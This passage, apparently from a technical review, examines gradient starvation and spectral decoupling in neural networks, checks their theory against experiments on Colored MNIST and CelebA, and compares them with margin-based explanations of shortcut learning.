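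However, most of the gap between the two responses comes from the features' loadings. At s₁ = 2 the features are equally strong, so there is no coupling, but z₁ is already seven times z₂. The loadings of feature 1 add up to 1.4 and those of feature 2 to only 0.2, because feature 2 has a negative loading on example 1. Starvation widens the ratio from 7:1 to about 23:1, and much of that change comes from the growth of z₁.

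In the first row, where feature 1 is absent, the weak feature reaches a response of 0.200, slightly less than when feature 1 is present and equally strong. When feature 1 is three times as strong as the weak feature, the response is 0.155, or 22% lower than in the first row. The response falls to about a quarter of its first-row value only when feature 1 is ten times as strong. This agrees with the view of Pezeshki and colleagues that starvation does damage when strengths differ widely and the features are coupled.

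The proof requires the coupling to be small, and the effect is then small too. With δ = 0.1, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 lowers z₂ by 3%, from 0.933 to 0.905. The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Optima and training time

Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem compares only the end points of training, so it doesn't support their conclusion that starvation "could slow down the learning of certain features". The equation for the residuals does contain a time t, but it describes gradient ascent on the dual problem, while a real network follows gradient descent on its weights. According to the paper's appendix, the two processes need not match along the way, and only their solutions coincide. In the two-example plot, the paths differ but meet at the same end points.

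The 2018 result and the 2021 theorem therefore describe different kinds of shortage. In the 2018 model, the rare feature is learned late, and more training would raise its response. The 2021 theorem applies once training is complete, so the shortage is permanent, but it exists only because weight decay stops the margins from growing. Without weight decay, the loss has no minimum on linearly separable data, so the weights grow forever and there is no zⱼ* to compare. This means the theorem does not cover some of the networks it is meant to explain, such as the ordinary network in the paper's experiment on coloured digits, which was trained without weight decay.

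The NTK regime also limits the type of suppression that can occur. The kernel features exist before training and stay fixed, so training neither creates nor erases them. A feature can only be suppressed in the sense that the network's response to it stays small. The theorem therefore describes under-weighted features and cannot support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that predictive features "fail to be discovered", which can apply only to a network whose features change as it learns.

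Pezeshki and colleagues also expect the result to hold beyond two features and two classes. They argue, without proof, that the same reasoning applies to each pair when there are more features. They also show how to adapt the Legendre transformation and the remedy built on it to more classes, but they do not prove a theorem on starvation for that case.

### The sign of the coupling

The theorem requires δ to be positive, so the strong feature must agree with the label on the example that the weak feature mainly helps classify. If δ is negative, the strong feature pushes that example towards the wrong class, and the derivative becomes positive. In the two-example case with δ = −0.6, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 leaves the response to feature 2 almost unchanged, moving it from 1.460 to 1.463. A shortcut that fails on the examples the weak feature helps classify does not starve that feature, much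 as an easy cue that misclassifies some training examples leaves them with large gradients.

Because the columns of U are orthogonal, a positive δ for the strong feature forces a loading of −δ on the weak one. In the theorem's setting, the starved feature therefore always hurts on one of the two examples. When the weak feature helps on both, as it does with δ = −0.6, it isn't starved.

The same geometry holds for larger training sets. Pezeshki and colleagues interpret a feature with only positive loadings as perfectly correlated with the labels. Two columns with only positive entries cannot be orthogonal, so at most one feature can have this property. Starvation is meant to explain cases where two cues, such as colour and shape, both predict every label correctly, but the theory cannot represent them as two perfectly predictive kernel features.

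### Kernel features and named cues

The 3:1 example, where a strong and a weak cue both predict every label, shows how the theory treats two such cues. The classifier is linear, so the derivatives are the inputs, and every row of the label-signed gradient matrix is (3, 1). Because the rows are identical, the matrix has only one singular direction with a strength above zero. This gives a single kernel feature, made of three parts strong cue and one part weak cue. The definition of starvation has no second feature to compare it with, even though the weak cue ended up with a confidence of 61% in this example.

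The bicycle example from the previous section gives two kernel features, but they are not the wheels and the bell. Suppose that one photograph shows both and another shows only the wheels, so that a linear classifier receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). The decomposition then gives

| | Strength | Part wheels | Part bell | Loading, both visible | Loading, wheels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
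| Strong feature | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Weak feature | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.85 | −0.53 | 0.85 |

The loadings have the form that the theorem requires, with δ = 0.53. But the strong kernel feature is a mixture of wheels and bell, and the weak one is wheels minus bell. The classifier gives the bell a weight of 0.32 · z₁ − 1.38 · z₂, so the bell gains weight if z₂, the response to the weak kernel feature, falls while z₁ stays the same. Starving a kernel feature can therefore increase the weight on the rarer cue.

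Kernel features sometimes have a simple meaning. In Kalvankar's setting, where points are spread evenly around a circle, the corresponding directions are waves of different frequencies, and the lowest-frequency waves are the strongest. Even there, they describe how quickly the output varies from one input to the next, rather than a property like colour or shape.

The theorem makes a feature stronger by raising s₁ while keeping s₂ and all the loadings fixed. Making a colour brighter in a set of images usually changes several of these at once. In the 3:1 example, doubling the strong cue changes the kernel feature from (3, 1) to (6, 1), so the feature itself changes along with its strength. Applying the theorem to colour and shape would require first showing that each lies mostly along its own kernel feature, and then measuring how the two are coupled.

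## Spectral decoupling and its authors' experiments

In the central equation of the 2021 derivation, the matrix K = U S² Uᵀ makes each example's residual depend on the residuals of the others. The coupling comes from the squared strengths S². Without them, K would shrink to U Uᵀ, the identity matrix, and each residual would settle on its own. Pezeshki and colleagues remove them by replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits:

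L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

They call this spectral decoupling (SD), after the spectrum of singular values that it removes from the equation. It takes one extra line of code, which adds the squares of the network's outputs to the loss. Using it doesn't require knowing which feature is the shortcut.

### How the strengths cancel

A squared logit is also a squared margin, because multiplying by a label of +1 or −1 does not change the square. (As in the derivation for weight decay, outputs are measured from their values before training.) The margins and the feature responses are related by the rotation U, which preserves the sum of squares, so the penalty can also be written in terms of the responses:

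Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² = Σᵢ mᵢ² = Σⱼ zⱼ²

Let cⱼ be the distance that the weights have moved along kernel feature j. The response is then zⱼ = sⱼ · cⱼ, and the two penalties compare as follows:

weight decay: (λ/2) · Σⱼ cⱼ²

spectral decoupling: (λ/2) · Σⱼ sⱼ² · cⱼ²

Weight decay penalizes a shift of a given length equally along every kernel feature. That shift adds more margin along a strong feature, so the same margin incurs a smaller penalty when it comes from strong features. Under SD, the penalty for a shift rises with the square of the feature's strength, which exactly removes this advantage.

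The rest follows the same steps as before. For fixed residuals, the best responses are

weight decay: zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ) · Σᵢ uᵢⱼ · rᵢ

spectral decoupling: zⱼ = (1/λ) · Σᵢ uᵢⱼ · rᵢ

In the weights, the new penalty contributes a factor S⁻², which meets the S² of the kernel and cancels it: U S² S⁻² Uᵀ = U Uᵀ = I. The equation for the residuals becomes

drᵢ/dt = η · [log((1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ) − rᵢ/λ]

Only example i appears in it. Every example has the same equation, so every example ends at the same margin m, which satisfies

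λ · m · (1 + exp(m)) = 1

A shorter derivation gives the same result. The new loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each margin, so if the weights can set every margin independently, minimizing the sum minimizes each term. The longer derivation relies on the same condition, because S⁻² exists only if every strength is above zero. A network with far more weights than examples usually meets this condition.

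Pezeshki and colleagues also give an informal reason why the penalty should help. Halfway through training, the network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned from other examples or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in the old feature raises the margins of every other example that contains it, including those on which the network is already confident, so it incurs a large penalty. Learning a new feature avoids this.

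Under plain cross-entropy, each example contributes to the weight update in proportion to r, which is always positive. Under SD, the contribution is proportional to r − λm, so it falls to zero when the example reaches the common margin and changes sign if the margin grows beyond it. The argument is therefore strongest for a new feature that occurs in examples whose margins are still low. A new feature that occurs in the same examples as the old one raises the same margins and incurs the same penalty.

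### The two-example case under the new penalty

In the two-example case with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.8, setting λ = 1 gives a common margin of about 0.40. The responses follow from the loadings alone:

z₁ = 0.401 · (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.56

z₂ = 0.401 · (0.8 − 0.6) ≈ 0.080

The strength s₁ appears in neither. The table compares these values with the responses under weight decay, calculated earlier for the same λ.

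| Strength s₁ | z₁, weight decay | z₂, weight decay | Ratio | z₁, SD | z₂, SD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.209 | 7:1 | 0.56 | 0.080 | 7:1 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.188 | 15:1 | 0.56 | 0.080 | 7:1 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.155 | 23:1 | 0.56 | 0.080 | 7:1 |
| 20 | 6.48 | 0.048 | 135:1 | 0.56 | 0.080 | 7:1 |

For s₁ = 6, SD roughly halves the weak response compared with weight decay. It cuts the strong response far more, and the ratio between them returns to its value when the features were equally strong. The weak feature again supplies 16% of the margin of example 2, instead of 5%.

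The small absolute values come from the choice of λ. With λ = 0.01, the common margin rises to about 3.4 and the responses rise to 4.7 and 0.67, but their ratio stays 7:1. That ratio comes from the loadings, so no value of λ changes it. SD removes only the part of the imbalance that is due to strength.

The cancellation also applies only to the end point of training. The blog post accompanying *Gradient Starvation* accordingly describes the penalty as decoupling the "fixed points" of the dynamics. Before reaching the end point, gradient descent still moves faster along strong features. Near the end point of the two-example case with s₁ = 6, the strong response closes its remaining gap nine times as fast as the weak one, because the rate is proportional to the squared strength. If training stops early, the network may still have learned the weak feature too little. Under plain cross-entropy,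 learning slows towards a standstill as the residuals vanish, but SD's penalty keeps the rate above a floor set by λ.

### What the optimum does to named cues

Balancing kernel features does not necessarily balance cues such as colour and shape. In both of the small examples used earlier, for instance, SD does nothing for the weaker cue.

In the 3:1 example, every input is its label times (3, 1). The gradient of the logit penalty also points along (3, 1), so the weights keep their ratio for any λ. With λ = 1, training ends at a margin of 0.40, with 0.36 from the strong cue and 0.04 from the weak cue, the same 9:1 split as without the penalty.

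The bicycle example turns out worse. One photograph shows wheels and a bell, the other only wheels. At the optimum of SD, both photographs must have the same margin. The photograph without a bell fixes the weight on the wheels at 0.40, which already gives the other photograph its full margin, so the weight on the bell must be zero. Weight decay with the same λ gives the wheels a weight of about 0.63 and the bell about 0.29. The 2018 paper raised concerns about this kind of cue, reliable but present in only some examples, and here the 2021 remedy removes it.

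These are linear classifiers with fixed inputs, trained to the optimum. A deep network learns its own features, and its training usually stops before the optimum, so spectral decoupling may still help it use a second cue. The derivation doesn't imply this benefit, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues began with a two-dimensional toy problem in which the points of each class form a crescent and the two crescents interlock. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons on two arrangements of the points. In the first, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that follows the crescents. In the second, the crescents are slightly further apart horizontally, leaving a gap of 0.1 between them. The network learned an almost straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate.

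A straight line through a gap of 0.1 cannot be more than 0.05 from the nearest points on both sides. Even so, the network was very confident on all the training points, and its loss was close to zero. With spectral decoupling added on the same points, the boundary curved again and stayed farther from the data.

They also tracked two of the kernel-feature responses during training. Opening the gap raised z₁ and lowered z₂. Adding SD held z₁ down and let z₂ grow. SD therefore raised the weak response in absolute terms, which it does not do in the two-example case at moderate strengths.

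Other common remedies did not produce a curved boundary. Those tested were longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the activations) and Adam (a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes). Changing the architecture or the coordinate system did not help either. The failure of weight decay fits the theory, since the theorem on starvation already assumes that weight decay is used.

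This experiment comes closest to the theory because it measures the responses the theory describes. It doesn't test the theorem, though, because moving the crescents apart changes the strengths, the loadings and the kernel features together. It also doesn't show that the curved boundary is better. If new points come from the same two crescents, both boundaries classify nearly all of them correctly. The curved one does better only if new points fall in the regions where the two boundaries classify points differently.

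### Perturbed photographs

A boundary close to the data is easy to cross, so a network with gradient starvation should be vulnerable to small changes in its input. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two collections of small photographs on which SD hardly changed ordinary accuracy. They altered the test images with perturbations of size 0.05, chosen to mislead the network.

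On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the perturbed images rose from 30.1% with ordinary training to 67.7% with SD. The perturbation lowered accuracy by 63 points with ordinary training and by 25 points with SD. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the perturbed images rose less, from 14.3% to 24.9%, and the drop caused by the perturbation shrank only from 55 points to 46.

The link to starvation is indirect. Nobody identified a feature in these photographs that ordinary training had suppressed and SD restored, so the result shows at most that the boundary moved away from the data. A penalty that shrinks the logits may also weaken the attack, which would make the network look more robust than it is. And because they chose λ by the average of clean and perturbed accuracy, they were partly tuning for accuracy on perturbed images.

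### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset of red or green handwritten digits in which colour is a known shortcut. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Colour agrees with the resulting labels in 80% of the images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. It agrees in only 10% of the test images, so a network that relies on colour does far worse than chance on them.

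The paper's own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses the difference between the two parts of the training data. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one in both parts, which rules out colour because colour is more reliable in one than in the other. REx (risk extrapolation), a later method, also compares the parts. SD has no such information, and Pezeshki and colleagues simply merged the two parts into one training set. They report these averages over ten runs:

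| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last row is the realistic upper limit for a network that ignores colour, since the flipped labels cap any such network's accuracy at 75%. SD comes within five points of that row and matches two methods that are given more information about the data.

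The blog post on *Gradient Starvation* reports that SD did not teach the network to ignore colour, based on a probe that presents shape and colour in four combinations. When the images contained colour but no digit, both the ordinary network and the SD network scored 9.4%, almost exactly what a network would score by following a colour that is right 10% of the time. The IRM network scored 49.6%, about what it would score by guessing. SD did make the predictions less confident. Their average entropy, which is zero for complete certainty, was 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the SD network. On digits with the test colours, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the SD network 67.2%.

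The authors' explanation is that the SD network learned both features, and that shape prevails over colour when both are present. But learning both features would not be enough to make shape prevail. Averaged over the training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, which gives log-odds of log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for colour and log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for shape. A classifier that learned both features perfectly and weighted each by its log-odds would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, so its accuracy would be 85% in training and 10% in the test.

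To score 68.4%, a network has to follow shape in most cases where shape and color predict different labels, and in about 90% of them if it recognizes every digit correctly. SD must therefore have made the network rely more on shape than on color, even though color predicts the labels better in the training data. This goes further than stopping color from starving shape.

The entropy of 0.41, if measured with natural logarithms, corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, very close to the 85% that colour warrants. Colour thus seems to have kept its proper weight, and shape must have received too much. Alternatively, colour may count for less when a digit is present. The network never saw colour without a digit in training, so its behaviour on such images may be poor evidence of how it combines the two.

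The network trained with SD was also far from the optimum that the theory describes. At that optimum, every training example has the same positive margin, including the quarter with flipped labels, so training accuracy would be 100%, but the network reached 70%. Its preference for shape therefore arose well before the point that the derivation describes. The ordinary network reached 91.1%, above the 85% possible using colour and shape together, so it had begun to memorise individual images.

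Pezeshki and colleagues trained the network without the penalty for the first 450 of 2,000 steps and then switched the penalty on. By then the network had had time to learn colour, so the experiment tests whether SD can correct an existing imbalance rather than prevent one. They chose the starting step and the size of the penalty by accuracy in the test environment, where colour is reversed, so their search would favour any setting that happens to make the network rely on shape.

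They acknowledge that all the methods in the comparison use the test environment for tuning, and in their blog post they call the practice "cheating" and the results a probe. They also observe that step 450 is about where ordinary overfitting begins, which one could detect without the reversed colours. That might give a fair way to choose the starting step, but not the size of the penalty. The experiment shows that some setting of SD leads the network to follow shape, but not that someone with only the training data would find it.

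### Celebrity portraits

CelebA is a more realistic test because its shortcut occurs naturally in the data. The task is to tell blond from dark hair in about 162,000 portraits of celebrities, of which only 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. The set-up comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which divides the portraits into four groups by hair colour and gender and scores a network by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. That paper also introduced an efficient training algorithm for group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Group DRO trains on the group with the highest loss, so it requires a gender label for every training portrait.

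Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy was 40.35% with ordinary training and 83.24% with SD, compared with 87.78% for group DRO. They also quote 81.24% for Learning from Failure, which trains one network to learn the bias and uses it to correct a second. SD's result is attractive because the method needs neither a second network nor gender labels in training.

Some evidence suggests that SD did more here than regularise. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ordinary training, 37.8% with a thousand times the usual weight decay, and 25.0% with early stopping. Preventing overfitting is therefore not enough to raise accuracy on blond men.

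However, results in the same paper make starvation a less obvious diagnosis. The ordinary network classified at least 99.9% of the training portraits correctly in every group, including blond men. Gender is a misleading cue for those men, so they must have kept large residuals, and kept supplying gradient, until the network fitted them some other way. The network learned something that worked for the blond men in the training set but failed for most of those in the test set, which looks more like memorisation than like a cue that never received a gradient signal.

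A simple baseline also does as well as SD. When *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* drew training portraits from the four groups equally often, worst-group accuracy was 83.3%, practically the same as SD's. The baseline uses gender labels in training, while SD used them only in tuning, because picking the settings with the best worst-group accuracy requires knowing which portraits show blond men.

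The settings deserve a closer look, because the method on CelebA was not the SD of the derivation. Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant that draws the logits towards a constant γ instead of zero:

(λ/2) · (f(x) − γ)²

They searched for λ and γ separately for each class and chose λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for class 0, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for class 1. They used separate penalties because class 0 has 5.65 times as many examples as class 1. This variant still decouples the examples, since each term of the loss contains only one margin. They write that the variant seemed to work better than plain SD on this task, but they give no score for plain SD.

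With these constants, the two classes no longer have the same target. At the minimum of the loss as written, examples of class 1 (blond hair, the rarer class) have a margin of 4.0, while examples of class 0 (dark hair) have a margin of about 1.6, or 1.9 if one reads γ as a target for the margin instead of the raw logit. The penalty therefore pushes the network to be much more confident on blond hair than on dark.

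That tilt could produce much of the gain by itself. The ordinary network's typical error on the worst group is to call a blond man dark-haired. Shifting all the outputs towards "blond" would correct some of these errors even if the network's features didn't change, but it would also cause more mistakes on dark-haired people. The three-point fall in average accuracy is consistent with this. One could test it by moving the ordinary network's decision threshold until its average accuracy fell by as much, then measuring its accuracy on blond men. Any part of the gain that this didn't reproduce could come from the decoupling.

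## The rival view that the preference for large margins is to blame

Spectral decoupling gives every training example the same margin at its optimum. Puli and colleagues argue that these equal margins, rather than the decoupling of kernel features, explain why the method reduces shortcut reliance. In their account, cross-entropy training moves towards the solution with the largest margins for the size of its weights, and that solution often uses the shortcut. If they are right, giving the core feature more gradient or more time won't stop the network from relying on the shortcut.

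### Where cross-entropy training leads

Once a classifier separates the training data, its weights keep growing for as long as training under cross-entropy continues. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up. For a linear classifier on linearly separable data, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

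w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates. An example's input margin is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the boundary given by ŵ is also the one farthest from its nearest examples, called the maximum-margin separator.

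This happens because, late in training, an example's residual is almost exactly exp(−m), where m is its margin. An example with a margin of 10 therefore affects the weights about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. Nearly all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so the weights approach a weighted sum of those examples' inputs, which is also the form of the maximum-margin solution.

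The result holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size, but the weights approach their final direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps.

For deep networks, the theorem covers only special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active neurons has stopped changing. The optimiser also matters. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data but did not approach the maximum-margin separator. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent, it behaved much as the theorem would suggest. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the weights doubled, while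 the error on held-out images fell slowly from 12.4% to 8.9%.

### Counterexamples and noise

A preference for large margins does not favour shortcuts by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show this with a dataset of only four distinct points. The core feature equals the label, and a shortcut of size B agrees with the label in most examples. Call the examples in which it points to the wrong class counterexamples. If a is the weight on the shortcut and b the weight on the core feature, the maximum-margin separator has to satisfy

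B · a + b ≥ 1 where the shortcut agrees with the label

−B · a + b ≥ 1 for a counterexample

Adding the two conditions gives b ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is a = 0 and b = 1. A single counterexample is enough to make the shortcut's weight in the separator zero, however large or frequent the shortcut is.

But Nagarajan and colleagues found that maximum-margin classifiers rely on shortcuts in tasks that are only slightly harder. They trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using a representation in which the two groups can be separated without error, and added a two-valued "background colour". The more closely the colour matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test images with the colour reversed.

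Digits differ from the four points in having details peculiar to single images. A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the shortcut has size 10 and the counterexample also contains a private detail of size 10. Multiplied by their labels, the inputs are

| | Shortcut | Core | Private detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterexample | −10 | 1 | 10 |

The weights (0, 1, 0), which use only the core feature, have length 1 and give both examples a margin of 1. The maximum-margin separator has weights (2/21, 1/21, 4/21), which give the same two margins with a length of only 0.22, so its boundary is 4.6 times as far from the examples as the core-only boundary. The shortcut supplies 95% of its margin on the ordinary example, and it gets the counterexample right only because of the private detail. A new counterexample, which lacks that detail, gets a margin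 of −19/21, so the classifier gets it wrong, even though the core feature determines every label.

### The linear perception task

Puli and colleagues turn this mechanism into a theorem. In their linear perception task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d parts:

x = (B · z, y, δ)

The shortcut z equals the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing. The core feature is the label itself, and δ consists of d − 2 standard normal random numbers that carry no information about the label.

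They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. After 50,000 passes over the data, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, and the classifier was right on every training example but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% of new counterexamples. It had used the noise to memorise the counterexamples in the training set.

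Their theorem concerns the maximum-margin separator for n training examples, of which k are counterexamples. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature does if

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n) and B > C₂ · √(d/k)

This holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set. It also implies that the separator classifies at most half of new counterexamples correctly.

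The proof compares the lengths of two kinds of weight vector. The first gives the core feature no weight and the shortcut a weight of about 1/B, so ordinary examples have a margin of 1 and counterexamples a margin of −1. To raise the counterexamples' margins to 1, it adds a multiple of the sum of their noise vectors. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this raises each counterexample's margin by an amount proportional to d but changes the other examples' margins only by an amount proportional to √d. Leaving out the smaller terms, the squared length is 4k/d + 1/B². Any classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut needs a squared length of roughly 10k/d or more, so the shortcut vector is shorter when B is large.

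With the values in the proof, the constant C₁ is about 5.6 million, so for a training set of 1,000 examples with a single counterexample, the theorem requires about 45 million input dimensions. A corollary extends the result to classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, but with these constants it requires more than 100 million examples. The theorem shows that a preference for large margins can favour a shortcut over a perfect core feature, but it does not cover the experiment with 300 dimensions and about 100 counterexamples.

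### Limits and paths

A classifier can rely on a shortcut because the maximum-margin separator uses it, or because training stopped long before reaching that separator. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the two failures to different properties of the data. A geometric skew makes the maximum-margin separator give weight to the shortcut. A statistical skew, an imbalance in how often the shortcut agrees with the label, affects a classifier trained by gradient descent for a finite time. They prove that in their class of easy tasks, a linear classifier ignores the shortcut if neither skew is present.

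The four-point case shows how long a statistical skew can last. In this example, B = 1, the steps are very short, and the shortcut is right nine times out of ten. When the classifier reaches 99% confidence on the ordinary examples, the shortcut has a weight of 1.14 and the core feature 3.45. The separator that training is approaching gives the shortcut no weight. The shortcut's weight then settles near 1.10, while the core feature's grows with log t. Bringing their ratio down to 1:10 takes about 1,700 times as long as reaching 99% confidence.

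A similar calculation casts doubt on how Puli and colleagues interpret their experiment. Let κ be the largest input margin that the shortcut and the noise could achieve without the core feature. The core feature adds the same margin to every example, so when the maximum-margin separator is scaled to a smallest margin of 1, its weight on the core feature is exactly 1/(1 + κ²). In the example with the private detail, κ² is 20, so the weight is 1/21, as found above.

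For 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions, κ is about 0.1 under a large-sample approximation. The core feature would then contribute 0.99 to the output and the shortcut about 0.09, and the maximum-margin separator would classify nearly all the test examples correctly. If this approximation is right, the classifier's failure after 50,000 passes is due to the training path or the optimiser, not the maximum-margin solution.

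Starvation would act along the training path. The same approximation suggests that the shortcut and noise can together separate 1,000 training examples only if there are more than about 256 dimensions. Once the examples are separated this way, all the residuals shrink and the core feature's weight almost stops growing. With 200 dimensions, training has to use the core feature, and a run of that size by Puli and colleagues reached 100% on the test, even though the shortcut kept some weight. With 800 dimensions, κ rises to about 0.9 and the shortcut contributes roughly as much as the core feature even at the maximum margin, so their explanation becomes plausible.

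### Equal margins as an alternative

If the core feature determines the label, a classifier that uses only that feature can give every example the same margin. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to ordinary examples than to counterexamples, unless the noise offsets the difference. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, when there are more examples than dimensions, the only linear classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples relies solely on the core feature. The noise is random, so it cannot exactly offset the difference in so many examples.

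They therefore propose margin control, a family of losses that fall until the margin reaches a certain size and rise as it grows further. In the formulas below, L(m) is cross-entropy, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and T, u and λ are settings chosen in advance.

| Loss | Formula | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | L(m · (1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.278 · T |
| σ-stitch | L(m) up to m = u, then L(2u − m) | u |
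| marg-log | L(m) + λ · log(1 + f(x)²) | depends on λ |
| SD | L(m) + λ · f(x)² | depends on λ |

In σ-damp, the factor in brackets shrinks the margin before it enters the loss, and it shrinks larger margins more. (The paper gives the minimum as 0.278 · T, which is the value of the margin after shrinking.) In σ-stitch, the loss curve is reflected at u, so the loss rises as the margin grows past u. The other two losses penalise the logit directly, and the last is spectral decoupling.

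The proof that equal margins rule out the shortcut does not apply to large networks, which have more weights than examples. The case with the private detail has three weights and two distinct examples, and the shortcut-based separator gives both examples a margin of exactly 1. Gradient descent from zero under SD would move towards weights in the same direction as that separator. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many equal-margin solutions exist when weights outnumber examples, and that something else must determine which one training reaches. They rely on experiments to show that it is usually a good one.

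### Synthetic and benchmark results

On the linear task, SD, σ-stitch and marg-log reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes over the data, and σ-damp came close. Ordinary weight decay helped much less. With 800 dimensions, a tiny penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties lowered it below the level reached with no penalty. This fits the margin account, since a classifier whose weights must stay small gets more margin per unit of weight from the large shortcut than from the core feature.

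Puli and colleagues repeated the test with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 200 neurons, using 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions. Ordinary training fitted every training example and drove the loss below 10⁻¹⁰, but after 40,000 passes test accuracy was still under 40%, which is worse than chance. Training with any of the four margin-control losses gave 100% test accuracy. The network has far more weights than examples, so the proof about equal margins does not explain this success.

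They then used three standard benchmarks. CelebA is the hair-colour task with gender as the shortcut. Waterbirds contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against the matching background. CivilComments involves recognising toxic online comments, where toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. For comparison, they included two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the examples that a first network got wrong, and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses a first network to guess the shortcut, then trains a second to form similar representations of examples with the same label.

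The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the shortcut. The second is for settings chosen by accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires only the class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
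| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| SD | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin-control loss beats ordinary training on every benchmark under both ways of choosing the settings. The results are more impressive when the settings are chosen without knowing the shortcut, because this addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments with SD, whose settings depended on that knowledge. In this case, SD still beats ordinary training by 7 to 13 points on all three benchmarks, while JTT does worse than ordinary training on two of them.

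The gains over a well-tuned baseline are much smaller than the rise from 40% to 83% in SD's first CelebA experiment. SD again scores above 80%, but ordinary training reaches 72.8% when its learning rate and weight decay are chosen for worst-group accuracy. That figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two runs. Only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay brought ordinary training above 60%, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, after its own settings had been tuned for each. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay work as margin control does, by keeping margins from growing. Consistent with this, the loss in the best ordinary run on CelebA was about equal for ordinary examples and counterexamples.

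The comparison also favours margin control because it had more settings to tune. On the image benchmarks, ordinary training had eight combinations of settings, while SD had twelve pairs of class targets for each of those eight. Some of the improvement may also come from shifting predictions towards the rarer class, as in SD's first CelebA experiment, because all the margin-control losses have separate settings for each class.

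### Two explanations of one penalty

Puli and colleagues conclude that the theory of starvation, the original explanation for why SD works, cannot explain its success on the linear task. The theorem on starvation assumes that each kernel feature belongs mainly to one example, which makes the examples nearly orthogonal. In the linear task, however, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value overlap heavily, because the shortcut alone adds B² = 100 to the inner product of their inputs. Puli and colleagues conclude that equal margins can explain why SD works there.

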